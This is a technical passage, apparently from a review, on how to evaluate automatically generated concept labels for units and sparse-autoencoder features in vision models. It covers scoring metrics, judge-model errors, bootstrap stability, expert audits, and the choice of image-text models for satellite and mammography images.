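The main score, SLQ-F1, combines precision and recall as 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall). Precision is the share of the judge's 1s that go to activating images, and recall is the share of activating images that get a 1.

Meissen and colleagues test each label on up to 100 active and 100 inactive images, so a judge that answers at random scores an F1 of 0.5. A judge that always answers 1 scores higher on the ordinary F1. The label "aerial view", for example, fits every tile, so it has a recall of 1, a precision of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67, although it does not distinguish active from inactive images. The values Meissen and colleagues report fit a different version, which averages the F1 for the active images and the F1 for the inactive ones. One of their labels has a precision of 0.76, a recall of 0.55 and an F1 of 0.43, which rules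 out the ordinary F1 because it cannot fall below both precision and recall. "Aerial view" scores 0.33 on the averaged version. The analyst should specify which version of F1 to use along with the pass mark.

Balanced test sets can also make a label look more useful than it is. Suppose the judge answers 1 for 90% of the active tiles and 10% of the inactive ones. On a balanced set, precision, recall and F1 are all 0.9. But if the channel is active on only 1% of an archive of 10,000 tiles, the judge picks 90 of the 100 active tiles and 990 of the 9,900 inactive ones, so its precision is only 8%. Meissen and colleagues balance their sets to reduce cost and to make units comparable. An analyst who wants to use a label to search her archive also needs its precision at the channel's real frequency.

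To check that SLQ measures what it should, they tested it on units whose meaning they knew. They used SynthFace, a set of computer-rendered faces whose true attributes are known from the rendering settings. For each of 14 attributes, such as "eyeglasses" and "beard", they fitted a linear classifier to the features of a general vision model and treated its direction as a unit. GPT-4.1, a multimodal model from OpenAI, then labelled these units from example images. Its labels reached an SLQ-F1 of 85.2%, compared with 88.2% for the true names. The true names fell short of 100% because the fitted directions do not match the attributes exactly.

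Correct names score well, and so do labels that mostly agree with them. The experiment is less informative about wrong labels. GPT-4.1 called the "red lipstick" unit "Dark/Black Lipstick" and the "dark hair" unit "Visible natural hair (no head coverings)", so some labels can be wrong even when the average differs by only three points. A stronger validation would also score deliberately wrong names and check that they score about 50%.

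The result on faces also does not validate SLQ on satellite images. The faces are aligned and fill much of the frame, and a general multimodal model has probably seen far more captioned faces than captioned Sentinel-2 tiles. On such tiles, where the SAE features had no known names, the best labelling setting averaged about 71%. The shortfall could come from wrong labels, features with no single meaning, or a judge model that cannot interpret the tiles, and the experiment on faces does not distinguish between these causes.

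Averages over hundreds of features are also more precise than the score of one label. When Meissen and colleagues repeated an evaluation with different random images, the average had a standard deviation of only 0.33 percentage points. For a single channel, a judge that is right on 160 of 200 tiles has an accuracy of 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 74% to 85%. If "greenhouses" scores two points higher than "warehouse roofs", that difference is therefore not enough reason to prefer it.

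### Correlations and generated images

A second score avoids yes-or-no answers. For the *simulation correlation*, an image-text model scores how well the label fits each held-out image, and the analyst correlates these scores with the unit's activations:

SCS = corr(aⱼ, uⱼ), with uⱼ = σ(Tₜ · Iⱼ).

aⱼ is the activation on image j, and uⱼ is the sigmoid σ of the cosine similarity between that image and the label. Cosine similarities cover a narrow range in which the sigmoid is almost a straight line, so it barely affects the correlation. The analyst therefore doesn't need the labelled images that Linear Explanations uses for calibration, but she still needs an image-text model that ranks tiles correctly by the concept, which labelling also required.

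The size of the correlation depends strongly on how often the unit fires. Suppose a channel is either on or off, and the similarities for its correct label average two standard deviations higher on active tiles than on inactive ones. Assuming normal distributions, a random active tile outscores a random inactive one about 92% of the time. The correlation is 0.71 if the channel is on for half the tiles but only 0.20 if it is on for 1% of them, although the label separates the tiles equally well in both cases. A low correlation for a sparse SAE feature is therefore weak evidence against its label, and is comparable only with values for units that fire about as often.

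A third approach produces new images from the label and checks whether they activate the unit. Bouanani and colleagues use a text-to-image model for this and compute two scores. The first divides the unit's average activation on the generated images by its highest activation on any probe image:

DMA = (average activation on generated images) / (highest activation on probe images).

DMA stands for diffusion mean activation, after the type of generator. A DMA near 1 means that pictures of the label activate the unit about as strongly as any image in the archive. However, one overexposed tile with an extreme activation lowers the score of every label for that unit. A unit that activates strongly on all images also gets a high DMA for any label.

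The second score, AUC (also called AUROC), deals with that case. It is the probability that a generated image activates the unit more than a random image does. Bouanani and colleagues use 500 everyday photographs as the random images. These would be a poor comparison for satellite tiles, because a unit that responds to anything seen from above would separate generated aerial pictures of greenhouses from photographs of kitchens, and "greenhouses" would appear to be correct. Random tiles from the archive are a better comparison, though the unit could still react to some peculiarity of generated images. Pictures generated for other labels would control for this.

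These two scores measure how the target model responds to images generated from the label, so no judge has to recognise the concept. However, the generator must draw the concept as the sensor would record it. A generator trained on web pictures may show a greenhouse from the ground, or from above with every pane visible, while a Sentinel-2 tile shows a few bright pixels in 13 bands. A low score could then be due to unsuitable images rather than a wrong label. For skin lesions, Bouanani and colleagues had no suitable generator and reported only the simulation correlation, using an image-text model for dermatology.

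| Score | What it compares | What it presupposes |
|---|---|---|
| SLQ | a judge's yes-or-no answers with the unit's active and inactive images | a multimodal model that recognises the concept in held-out images |
| Simulation correlation | an image-text model's similarities with the unit's activations | an image-text model that ranks images correctly by the concept |
| DMA | activations on generated images with the highest activation on probe images | a generator that draws the concept as the sensor would record it |
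| AUC on generated images | activations on generated images with activations on random ones | such a generator, and random images that differ from its output mainly in the concept |

### When labeller and judge make the same mistake

In the SLQ experiments, GPT-4.1 judged all the labels, including those it had written. Suppose a channel activates on greenhouses in satellite images, and the model mistakes greenhouses for solar farms. It labels the channel "solar farms". As the judge, it then answers 1 for new tiles with greenhouses and 0 for tiles with neither greenhouses nor solar farms. The label gets a perfect score because the model makes the same mistake when labelling and judging, but an analyst who reads it will think the channel detects solar farms. Tiles with real solar farms could expose the mistake, since the judge would answer 1 and the channel would not activate. If the archive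 contains hardly any such tiles, the score stays high.

Using a different model as judge removes part of the problem. Meissen and colleagues also had Qwen3-VL, an openly available model, write labels for SynthFace features, and GPT-4.1 judged these alongside its own labels. With random inactive images for contrast and the best settings for each model, Qwen3-VL's labels scored 66.9% and GPT-4.1's scored 65.9%, so GPT-4.1 showed no sign of favouring its own wording. Even so, two models can fail to recognise the same concepts, especially if both learned from web images that contain few satellite tiles. The same applies when CLIP is the labeller and another web-trained image-text model is the judge.

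With even a few tiles whose content she knows, the analyst can directly measure how accurately the judge recognises a concept. Suppose the judge recognises 70% of tiles with greenhouses and correctly rejects 90% of those without. Even for a channel that responds perfectly to greenhouses, the label "greenhouses" would then score only 80% accuracy on a balanced set, so a score of 78% would be close to the maximum. The vaguer label "bright rectangles" might score higher simply because the judge recognises bright rectangles more reliably.

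Even a judge without blind spots can approve the wrong word when two concepts occur together. Meissen and colleagues work this out for a unit that tracks its true concept with an F1 of φ. Let c be the share of images with the true concept that also fit the wrong label, and assume that the same share applies in reverse. If the unit's errors are independent of the overlap, the wrong label scores roughly

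F1 ≈ c · φ.

For example, greenhouses and irrigation ponds might share 90% of their tiles. A channel that detects greenhouses with an F1 of 0.95 would then score about 0.86 for "irrigation ponds". A channel that detects ponds, but less reliably, could get the same score, so the analyst can't distinguish the two cases by the score alone. The analyst also needs some test tiles that show greenhouses without ponds and others that show ponds without greenhouses.

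### Would other tiles give the same label?

A label that changes whenever the probe images change slightly is unlikely to describe the unit well. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) measure this with the *bootstrap* in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*. They draw N images at random with replacement from the N probe images, so some images occur more than once and others not at all. They run the labelling method on this sample and record the winning concept, and they do this 100 times. Then they add concepts to a set, starting with the most frequent, until the set accounts for at least 95 of the 100 runs.

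In 100 runs, the analyst's channel might get "warehouse roofs" 58 times, "greenhouses" 30 times, "solar farms" 8 times and other phrases 4 times. The first two phrases account for 88 runs and the first three for 96, so the set contains three phrases. Reporting all three is more honest than reporting "warehouse roofs" alone. If one phrase came up in 97 runs, the set would contain only that phrase.

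When Yan and colleagues applied this to channels of an ImageNet ResNet-50, CLIP-Dissect's labels varied more than Network Dissection's and included abstract words such as "fostering" and "bibliographic". They suggest that Network Dissection is more stable because it uses the location of a channel's response. Repeating the labelling takes little compute with CLIP-Dissect, which can reuse its table of similarities, but a multimodal model would have to generate 100 labels for each unit.

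Yan and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the probability that the set contains the right concept. The proof assumes that the right concept is on the list and that its true similarity to the unit exceeds every other concept's by a fixed margin. If the right concept is missing from the list, all 100 runs may agree on the same wrong phrase. Every sample comes from the same archive, so resampling cannot reveal a bias that affects the whole archive. For satellite tiles, the analyst should again draw whole regions instead of single tiles.

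The same theory shows how many images a labelling score needs. If the score is accuracy, the share of images on which the concept and the unit agree, then with probability 1 − δ the measured and true values differ by at most

r = √(ln(2M/δ) / 2N)

for all M phrases on the list at once. With 20,000 phrases, 10,000 tiles and δ = 0.05, r is 0.026, and the winning phrase is at most 2r, or about five percentage points, worse than the best one. With 1,000 tiles, the possible loss grows to 16 points. The length of the list matters much less, since cutting it to 1,000 phrases lowers r only from 0.026 to 0.023.

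Rare concepts need far more images when the score is AUROC, because its bound also depends on how often the concept occurs. For a concept that occurs in one tile in a thousand, the bound is about 32 times as large as for accuracy, which makes it useless with 10,000 tiles. Accuracy converged fastest in the simulations by Yan and colleagues, even for rare concepts, but it can be uninformative. If a unit is active on 5% of tiles, a phrase that fits no tile is 95% accurate. The bounds also require independently drawn images, so 10,000 tiles from a few valleys count as fewer than 10,000 independent images.

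### Controls and existing annotations

Each of these scores needs a baseline. The analyst can get one by running the whole procedure, including the test, on the shuffled activations she used to set the labelling threshold. The labeller will still write something, perhaps "fields and roads", but the SLQ accuracy should be about 0.5. A clearly higher value points to a mistake in the procedure, such as using the same tiles in both the labelling and test sets.

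Shuffling activations between single tiles is a lenient control because it also destroys their geographic clustering. A channel that fires throughout one province would pass this control with any phrase that describes the province's landscape. Swapping the activations of whole regions instead preserves the clusters and makes the control stricter.

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) tested the scores themselves by comparing trained SAEs with two related controls, random activations and an SAE with random, untrained weights. The untrained SAE is the harder comparison, since even a random direction in a feature space tends to take similar values on similar images. One established score, the similarity of the images that activate a feature, barely differed between the three conditions. Another, which measures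 how well the SAE preserves the neighbourhoods of the original features, was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones. A panel of similar-looking tiles is therefore weak evidence that a channel has a nameable meaning.

Klotz and colleagues' scores did separate trained SAEs from the controls, but computing them requires concept annotations. The researchers used bird photographs with 312 annotated attributes and everyday scenes with object labels. For each annotated concept, they look for SAE features that are active on the same images, and measure the match with F1. Because an SAE can split a concept across several features, the method can combine up to three features and count the combination as active if any of them is.

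Suppose a land-cover map marks 100 tiles as "water". One feature is active on 50 tiles, 48 of them water, and another on 45 different tiles, 42 of them water. Their F1 scores are 0.64 and 0.58. Together they cover 90 of the 100 water tiles with 5 errors, for an F1 score of 0.92. If they were tested separately, "water" would seem a mediocre label for both, although one may be a good detector of lakes and the other of rivers. An SAE with more features has more combinations that match a label by chance, so Klotz and colleagues subtract an untrained SAE's score.

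They then checked whether matched features respond to the concept itself. An image editor changed one attribute of a bird, such as a solid breast to a spotted one, or removed one kind of object from a scene, and the researchers discarded failed edits. Features matched to an added attribute should switch on, and those matched to a removed attribute should switch off. The score is

TAPAScore = Δ_add − Δ_rem,

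where each Δ is the average change in whether any matched feature is active. If every pair both adds and removes an attribute, perfect features score 1 − (−1) = 2, and features that ignore the edits score 0.

The two tests sometimes gave conflicting results. For one common type of SAE trained on the bird images, the match with annotations improved up to 2,048 features, while the response to edits peaked at a smaller size and then fell sharply. For the everyday scenes, SAEs that matched the annotations better did not generally respond better to edits. A match on existing images, like a high SLQ, can come from something that appears alongside the concept.

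The analyst may not need to commission annotations of this kind, because land-cover maps exist for many places. If a label corresponds to a map class, she can compare the channel's active tiles with the tiles mapped as that class. Where the map outlines the class precisely, she can do a stricter check by measuring the outline's overlap with the activation grid. Klotz and colleagues note that the quality and detail of the annotations limit such a test. For example, she cannot use a map that puts greenhouses and warehouses in one "built-up" class to decide between her two candidate labels. Satellite archives also allow a natural version of the editing test, because they contain repeated images of the same place. Tiles from just before and just after someone built a greenhouse differ in few other ways if both are from the same season.

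### Expert review

Some questions have to be answered by someone who knows the images. In *Histoscope* (2026), Hossain, Bell and colleagues ran a blinded study of SAE features from a model of colorectal tissue. For each feature, two pathologists decided whether a panel of tissue patches showed a single concept, which would make the feature *monosemantic*. The SAE has 49,152 features, 250 of them active per patch, according to the accompanying model page, mnhcorp's *Histoscope UNI/SPIDER TopK SAE*.

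The pathologists judged 82% of the panels monosemantic overall. The software had classified features by how selectively they respond to one diagnostic class. The pathologists confirmed all 50 features it had classified as monosemantic, but also judged 32 of the 38 it had classified as polysemantic to be monosemantic. Together, that is 82 of 88 features, or 93%, so the overall 82% must include other panels or count the ratings differently.

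The result for the 38 features makes the perfect 50 less impressive, because the pathologists found a single concept in most panels whatever the software had predicted. Hossain and colleagues explain that most of the 32 features captured tissue structures that occur in several diagnostic classes. Similarly, a channel in a satellite-image model that responds to long straight edges would fire for runways, canals and roads and still have one meaning. Showing experts panels of randomly chosen patches would test how readily they see a common theme where there is none. The study also concerned the coherence of features, which doesn't guarantee correct labels, since two experts may agree that a panel shows one thing while the automatic label names another.

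To test the labels, the analyst can commission an audit. She draws 50 labels at random from all the units that received one, since the highest-scoring units are probably easier to name. An expert in land use accepts 40 of them, which gives an acceptance rate of 80%. The *Wilson interval* indicates how far the rate for all labels might differ from this. With p̂ = 0.8, n = 50 and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is

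(p̂ + z²/2n ± z · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n) = (0.838 ± 0.117) / 1.077,

or about 67% to 89%. The audit rules out a procedure that is right half the time, but not one that is wrong for nearly a third of the units. With 160 acceptances among 200 labels, the interval would narrow to about 74% to 85%. Wilson intervals also behave sensibly at the extremes. For 50 acceptances out of 50, the interval runs from 93% to 100%, whereas the simplest textbook formula would give no uncertainty at all.

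An expert who sees a label beside the channel's most active tiles may accept any phrase that roughly fits, and she learns nothing about the rest of the activation range. To estimate how often she accepts wrong labels, the analyst can mix in decoys, which are labels taken from other units. If she accepts 20% of the decoys, and would accept every correct label and 20% of the wrong ones, then a share π of correct labels produces an acceptance rate of π + 0.2(1 − π). An acceptance rate of 0.8 therefore gives π = 0.75. Real errors, such as "warehouse roofs" for greenhouses, are harder to spot than random decoys, so the true share may be lower.

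In a more demanding design, the expert sees the label and 20 held-out tiles in random order, without the activations, and marks the tiles that show the concept. She thus replaces the multimodal model in the SLQ test. Testing 50 labels takes 1,000 decisions, or just under three hours at ten seconds each.

These decisions give the analyst a small set of concept annotations, which she did not have at the start. As training data, they would cover few concepts. At 30 example images per concept, which was enough for some concept activation vectors, a vocabulary of 500 concepts would need 15,000 images. An audit needs far fewer annotations because its precision depends mainly on the number of labels she samples. Fifty labels give nearly the same interval for a network with 500 units as for one with 50,000.

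The same sample can also correct the pass rate of an automatic test run on every unit. Suppose that SLQ, with a pass mark fixed in advance, passes 85% of all labels. Among the 50 audited labels, it passes the 40 that the expert accepted and 4 that she rejected. It therefore overstates her acceptance rate by 8 percentage points, and the corrected estimate is 77%. The standard error of this estimate is about 3.8 points, compared with 5.7 for the expert's decisions alone, because she and SLQ rarely disagree. If they disagreed often, the correction would add noise, and the audit alone would give a more precise estimate.

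Researchers have already used small expert references to identify a method that did not work. *Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers* (Lazard, Bouzid and colleagues, 2026) explains predictions about tissue slides with concepts from a general list, and tests the explanations on seven tasks for which pathologists had curated reference descriptions. Explanations that used only a few concepts recovered a substantial part of the known tissue structure. Dense explanations, which spread the prediction over the whole list, did no better than a random baseline.

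## Choosing the image-text model

All five labelling procedures rely on an image-text model, so none of them can make a distinction that the model cannot. If CLIP cannot tell greenhouses from warehouse roofs, the analyst's channel will get one of the two labels by chance. More tiles, a longer concept list or a better scoring rule would not help.

A practitioner can use CLIP as released or choose a *domain-specific image-text model*, one trained or adapted on images from a single field. Several exist for satellite images. Their accuracy varies so much between data sets that published figures can narrow the choice but can't identify the best model for a new data set.

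### How well CLIP recognises satellite scenes

A quick way to see what an image-text model recognises is to build a classifier from class names. EuroSAT, with its ten land-cover classes, is the most common test for Sentinel-2 tiles, and guessing would give about 10%. CLIP comes in several sizes. ViT-B/32 cuts a 224 by 224 image into 49 patches of 32 by 32 pixels, ViT-B/16 cuts it into 196 smaller patches, and ViT-L/14 is a larger network with smaller patches still. Three research groups have published these accuracies on EuroSAT, in per cent:

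| Model | Mall and colleagues | Zavras, Michail and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Modality Gap* | Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *FarSLIP* |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 47.6 | 44.5 | 22.0 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 53.6 | 53.8 | 32.8 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | – | 63.7 | – |
| RemoteCLIP ViT-B/32 | 38.6 | – | 28.5 |

The same CLIP model scores 22% in one study and 48% in another. The wording of the prompts, the conversion of Sentinel-2 bands to colour and the choice of test tiles can all cause such differences. RemoteCLIP, a version of CLIP adapted to satellite and aerial images, scores 6.5 points higher than CLIP in the newest study and 9 points lower in the oldest. An analyst who relied on just one of these papers could choose the wrong model for her own phrases and tile rendering.

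CLIP is weak on satellite and aerial images. Zavras and colleagues point out that the largest deficit in CLIP's original evaluation was on EuroSAT, where CLIP trailed a supervised ResNet-50 baseline by 37 percentage points. Li and colleagues measured an average of 46.8% for CLIP ViT-B/16 over eight satellite and aerial data sets, ranging from 19.9% on FMoW to 65.9% on AID. These data sets have different numbers of classes, so the range reflects their difficulty as well as CLIP's ability.

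Scene classes are also coarser than most labels an analyst wants. *A Vision Centric Remote Sensing Benchmark* (Adejumo, Yeganli and colleagues, 2025) uses pairs of images that look different but that CLIP ViT-L/14 treats as nearly identical. Each pair has a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP and below 0.6 in DINOv2, a vision model trained without text. The benchmark has 300 questions on 95 such pairs, about details such as the number, position and orientation of objects. People answered 91.7% correctly. GPT-4o, the best multimodal language model tested, scored 45.3% under a rule that gave credit only if it answered the questions for both images of a pair correctly.

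The researchers selected the pairs because CLIP fails on them, so the benchmark does not show how often CLIP fails. Naming also remains possible at a similarity of 0.95. Two image vectors of length 1 with that similarity are √(2 − 2 · 0.95) ≈ 0.32 apart, and their similarities to any phrase can differ by at most this distance. In the harbour example, all similarities lay between 0.18 and 0.31, so a difference of 0.32 would be more than enough. The pairs do suggest that CLIP may miss counts, directions and layouts, so the analyst should test these before she puts phrases such as "north-south runway" on her list. Multimodal models have improved since early 2025, but this version of CLIP still assigns the same vectors to the 95 pairs.

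### Training on satellite captions

The most direct remedy is to continue CLIP's training on satellite images with captions. Most of these captions come from other data. RemoteCLIP combines existing caption sets with sentences generated from the boxes and masks of annotated objects. SkyCLIP uses OpenStreetMap, a public map that volunteers maintain. GeoRSCLIP trains on RS5M, a set of 5 million images, some filtered from public image-text collections and the rest captioned by a model.

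Li and colleagues compared these models with CLIP and with their own FarSLIP, all in the ViT-B/32 size. The segmentation column gives the average intersection over union between predicted and true regions:

| Model | EuroSAT accuracy (%) | Classification, mean of eight data sets (%) | Segmentation, mean of eight data sets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 22.0 | 39.7 | 27.3 |
| RemoteCLIP | 28.5 | 46.2 | 23.2 |
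| SkyCLIP | 33.3 | 53.0 | 26.8 |
| GeoRSCLIP | 41.3 | 58.2 | 28.3 |
| FarSLIP, second stage | 49.3 | 60.1 | 30.5 |

All four adapted models classify whole scenes better than CLIP on average, but RemoteCLIP and SkyCLIP are worse than CLIP at marking where things are. RemoteCLIP's classification results also vary widely between datasets, gaining 30 points on AID but losing about 5 on each of FMoW, SkyScript and MillionAID. This matters for naming units because the analyst does not know in advance what her channel responds to. A good score on AID does not help her if the channel responds to something that RemoteCLIP's captions rarely mention.

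Ye, Zhuge and Zhang had the same problem when they tried to improve segmentation systems that accept any class name. In *Towards Open-Vocabulary Remote Sensing Image Semantic Segmentation* (2025), they trained two such systems on 51,846 annotated satellite and aerial images, once with CLIP and once with RemoteCLIP. Replacing CLIP with RemoteCLIP lowered the average score on four test sets from 27.6% to 19.9% for CAT-SEG and from 18.0% to 13.5% for SCAN. They attribute the drop to RemoteCLIP generalising less well because it learned from far less data than CLIP.

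Ye and colleagues also changed the patch size, comparing CLIP ViT-B/16 with RemoteCLIP ViT-B/32. In Li and colleagues' segmentation results, switching from CLIP ViT-B/16 to CLIP ViT-B/32 lowers the score by 5.0 points, and switching from there to RemoteCLIP lowers it by another 4.1. Larger patches may therefore explain roughly half of the drop that Ye and colleagues saw. The rest supports their explanation, although GeoRSCLIP's better results suggest that the problem is RemoteCLIP's training data rather than domain adaptation itself.

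Ye and colleagues got their best result by keeping CLIP and adding a second encoder, which they had trained on satellite images without text. The combination scored 31.3%, compared with 27.9% for CLIP alone. Replacing CLIP with RemoteCLIP in the combination lowered the score to 19.6%. The analyst could similarly label each unit with both CLIP and a domain-specific model, then use the disagreements as a short list of units to inspect. Agreement is weaker evidence that a label is correct than it seems, because most satellite models start from CLIP's weights and may keep its errors.

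### Learning from ground photographs and from regions

Mall and colleagues avoided captions altogether by linking satellite tiles to photographs taken on the ground. A tile can contain many photographs, so their method, GRAFT, has to bring its vector S close to all of them. For a tile with n photographs, whose CLIP vectors are G₁ to Gₙ, the training loss is

L = −(1/n) Σⱼ log [ exp(S · Gⱼ / τ) / Σ_b exp(S · G_b / τ) ].

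The sum in the denominator covers all photographs in the batch, and the constant τ controls how strongly the loss concentrates on those closest to the tile. The loss is small when the tile's own photographs are closer to it than photographs from other tiles are. With n = 1, the loss has the same form as CLIP's loss for matching an image to its caption.

Mall and colleagues report that GRAFT ViT-B/16 reached 63.8% on EuroSAT, ten points above CLIP, but with ViT-B/32 the gain was only 0.2 points. The gains were more consistent on BigEarthNet, a larger Sentinel-2 collection whose tiles can belong to several classes. Mean average precision (mAP), which is high when tiles that show a class rank above those that do not, rose from 23.1% to 32.5% for ViT-B/16 and from 21.3% to 29.3% for ViT-B/32. In phrase searches of BigEarthNet, precision over the first 20 results rose from 33.1% to 53.9%. This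 task is close to naming units, since both depend on how a phrase ranks tiles.

A second version of GRAFT uses the exact position of each photograph and aligns the photograph only with the patch where it was taken. It can therefore learn that a stadium is in one corner of a tile and a car park in another, which suits units that respond to small objects. Mall and colleagues sampled locations uniformly so that cities would not dominate, and allowed at most 25 photographs per tile.

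FarSLIP uses annotations to address small objects. CLIP's image encoder computes a vector for every patch and one summary vector for the whole image, but its training compares only the summary vector with text. Li and colleagues observe that in satellite images this vector often represents whatever covers the most ground. For a tile of cropland with one greenhouse, it would mostly represent cropland, so a channel that responds to the greenhouse might get the label "fields".

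Li and colleagues tested two ways of training an image-text model to match objects to their names, using about 200,000 images with more than a million annotated objects. Cropping each object and training the crop's summary vector to match the name worked better. For ViT-B/16, this raised classification from 50.6% to 58.7% and segmentation from 34.5% to 35.4%. Training the patch vectors inside the object's outline to match the name made both classification and segmentation worse. Segmentation fell to 30.4%, and patches with similar content no longer had similar vectors.

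The final model is trained in two stages. In the first, it learns from RS5M's captions while its patch vectors inside a region are trained to match those of an enlarged crop of that region. In the second, it learns from captions and cropped objects. Li and colleagues also found that freezing the text encoder during the first kind of training lowered classification accuracy from 65.2% to 62.5%, and suggest that CLIP's text encoder covers too little of the field's vocabulary. This is a drawback for methods that leave the text encoder unchanged, including GRAFT.

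FarSLIP has the best averages in these comparisons, but its developers ran them. The second stage of training raised the ViT-B/16 model's overall average but lowered its EuroSAT score from 59.8% to 55.5%. FarSLIP also has not been tested in GRAFT's evaluation, where plain CLIP scored 21 points higher on EuroSAT than it did in FarSLIP's, so comparing FarSLIP's 59.8% with GRAFT's 63.8% does not show which model is better.

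### Bands that a colour image leaves out

Colour images leave out the other Sentinel-2 bands, so "green field" may be the best available label for a channel that separates healthy crops from stressed ones. The analyst could display the near-infrared band as red, as is common in mapping, because healthy plants reflect near-infrared light strongly. But CLIP was trained on ordinary photographs and may then match these images to "red soil".

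Zavras and colleagues tried to connect all the bands to language. They first fine-tuned CLIP on colour versions of BigEarthNet tiles, with land-cover classes in place of captions, and took a weighted average of its old weights W₀ and new weights W₁:

W = (1 − α)W₀ + αW₁.

At α = 0.5, the averaged ViT-B/32 model gained 14 points on EuroSAT and lost fewer than 4 on ImageNet. At α = 1, which uses only the fine-tuned weights, it fell to 17.2% on EuroSAT, so fine-tuning on one satellite collection had nearly erased its ability to classify tiles from another.

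They then trained a separate encoder that takes the full set of Sentinel-2 bands. The loss is the squared distance between the new encoder's vector for a tile and the averaged model's vector for the colour version of that tile, plus a small term for predicting the land-cover classes. On BigEarthNet, the new encoder reached an mAP of 74.6%, compared with 48.6% for the averaged colour model and 15.2% for CLIP. On EuroSAT, it reached only 23.8%, compared with 44.5% for CLIP.

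The gain on BigEarthNet comes more from the class labels than from the additional bands. The colour model with α = 1 was trained on the same labels and scored 76.3%, slightly more than the encoder with all the bands. When Zavras and colleagues trained the multispectral encoder on the labels alone, it reached 81.4%, so the bands may add about 5 points, although the two networks also differ in design.

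The loss limits what the encoder can learn from the infrared. Two fields that look the same in colour get nearly the same target vector, even if they differ greatly in the infrared. Only the loss term for land-cover classes trains the encoder to separate them, and only if they belong to different classes. The encoder would not learn to tell healthy wheat from stressed wheat if the map labels both "arable land".

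Zavras and colleagues attribute the low score on EuroSAT to the training objective, which allowed several classes per tile, while EuroSAT allows one. The two collections also differ in processing, since only BigEarthNet's tiles are corrected for the atmosphere. A test without class names suggests a wider problem. Given a multispectral tile, the encoder placed the matching colour tile among its first five results 30% of the time on BigEarthNet but only 0.4% on EuroSAT. Such an encoder may therefore not work on an archive with different processing.

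Radar loses even more in conversion. Sentinel-1's two polarisations fill only two of the three colour channels, so the analyst has to construct the third, for instance from their ratio. Brightness then represents echo strength, and calm water appears black. CLIP may match a black area with "shadow" or "night". Zavras and colleagues present their method as a blueprint for other sensors, but their experiments cover only Sentinel-2. To label a unit in a radar model, the analyst can give the image-text model optical tiles of the same places, taken at about the same time. The label then describes what is visible there, which may be related to the radar signal without being what the unit detects.

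### A mammography model as the source of labels

*Mammo-CLIP Dissect* (Salahuddin, Dorszewski and colleagues, 2025) keeps the scoring from CLIP-Dissect, a labelling procedure, but replaces CLIP with Mammo-CLIP, an image-text model for breast X-rays. Mammo-CLIP's developers trained it on 25,355 mammograms with their radiology reports from one American medical centre, and on VinDr-Mammo, a public collection. VinDr-Mammo has no reports, so the developers used templates to generate some from its annotations.

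Of the 763 concepts in the list, 369 relate to mammography and come from the standard reporting vocabulary, the data sets and two radiologists. The other 394 are everyday words for objects, materials, colours and nature. The probe images are mammograms from VinDr-Mammo. Salahuddin and colleagues count a concept as learned by a network if the concept's score for the network's units reaches the average score in that layer.

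For Mammo-CLIP's own image encoder, 298 concepts counted as learned and 465 did not. Of the 465, 129 relate to mammography, so 240 of the 369 mammography concepts (65%) counted as learned, compared with 58 of the 394 everyday ones (15%). The everyday concepts serve as an unplanned control because few of them can describe anything in a mammogram. The 15% is therefore a rough estimate of how often a concept passes the threshold despite being absent from the images.

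After removing near-duplicates, the researchers examined 54 missing mammography concepts. Of these, 24, such as "silicone" and "radial folds", belong to ultrasound or magnetic resonance imaging, so their absence is a good sign. Six concern architectural distortion, in which the breast tissue is pulled out of its normal pattern. Such distortion matters for diagnosis but is subtle and may be rare in the training data. These results alone don't show whether the target network has no unit for it or Mammo-CLIP cannot recognise it.

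Individual labels often had only one correct word. For one late channel, all five of the best concepts contained "calcification", and all five of the most active images showed calcifications, small calcium deposits that appear as bright spots. A radiologist confirmed three of the five concepts. "Secretory calcification" was not in the images, and "stable calcification" cannot be judged from a single image because it requires a comparison over time. For another channel, four of the five best concepts mentioned implants, and four of the five most active images showed them. But half of the 84 probe images in that test contained implants, so five random images would include at least four with implants about 18% of the time.

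Fine-tuning changed the concept counts only modestly. Salahuddin and colleagues adapted Mammo-CLIP's image encoder to four tasks, including detecting suspicious calcifications, where it reached an AUROC of 0.975. In the last layer they examined, this classifier had seven concepts for the shape of calcifications, up from four before fine-tuning. Most of the new ones describe benign types, such as "eggshell calcification", while "amorphous calcification", which can indicate cancer, disappeared. Fine-tuning for masses hardly changed the number of mass concepts, and fine-tuning for breast density slightly reduced the number of density concepts. The researchers suspect that the shift in calcification concepts may partly reflect the keyword rather than finer medical distinctions.

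### When the model labels its own descendants

In these results, Mammo-CLIP labelled the units of its own image encoder and of four classifiers that started from the same weights. A late channel's activations feed into the image vector that Mammo-CLIP compares with text, so some agreement between channel and phrase is built in. If the encoder confuses a mass with a patch of dense tissue, the channel and the image vector are likely to contain the same confusion, and the label "mass" will fit well despite the error. The analyst would have the same problem if she used GeoRSCLIP to label a network derived from it.

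Self-labelling can still show which words a network associates with a unit, but not whether the images contain what those words describe. A unit in a fine-tuned classifier may also have learned a distinction that Mammo-CLIP does not represent. Mammo-CLIP would then have no good phrase for it, and a concept that the classifier had refined could look lost.

The main comparison in *Mammo-CLIP Dissect* tests whether a network learns more mammography concepts from mammograms than from ImageNet. The network trained on mammograms had far more, but the researchers also used a different labelling model for each network. They labelled the ImageNet network with its own image encoder and a text encoder for biomedical language. The paper describes no joint training of these two encoders, and without it an image vector cannot be expected to lie near the vector for the text that describes it. The labels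 would then be close to arbitrary, which is consistent with "Shih-Tzu" and "goblet" appearing among the concepts for mammograms.

An additional experiment in the appendix uses ordinary CLIP to label both networks, with the same 5,000 photographs from 20 ImageNet classes as probe images. This time the ImageNet network had more concepts of both kinds, including more mammography concepts, although the probe images included no mammograms. So the number of concepts above a threshold is a poor measure of what a network has learned about a field.

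A fair comparison would use Mammo-CLIP to label both networks on the same mammograms. This comparison would still favour Mammo-CLIP's own encoder, so a second mammography model with a different design and training data should repeat the labelling. VinDr-Mammo also records where radiologists found masses and calcifications, and these locations could confirm some labels without an image-text model.

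### What this means for satellite units

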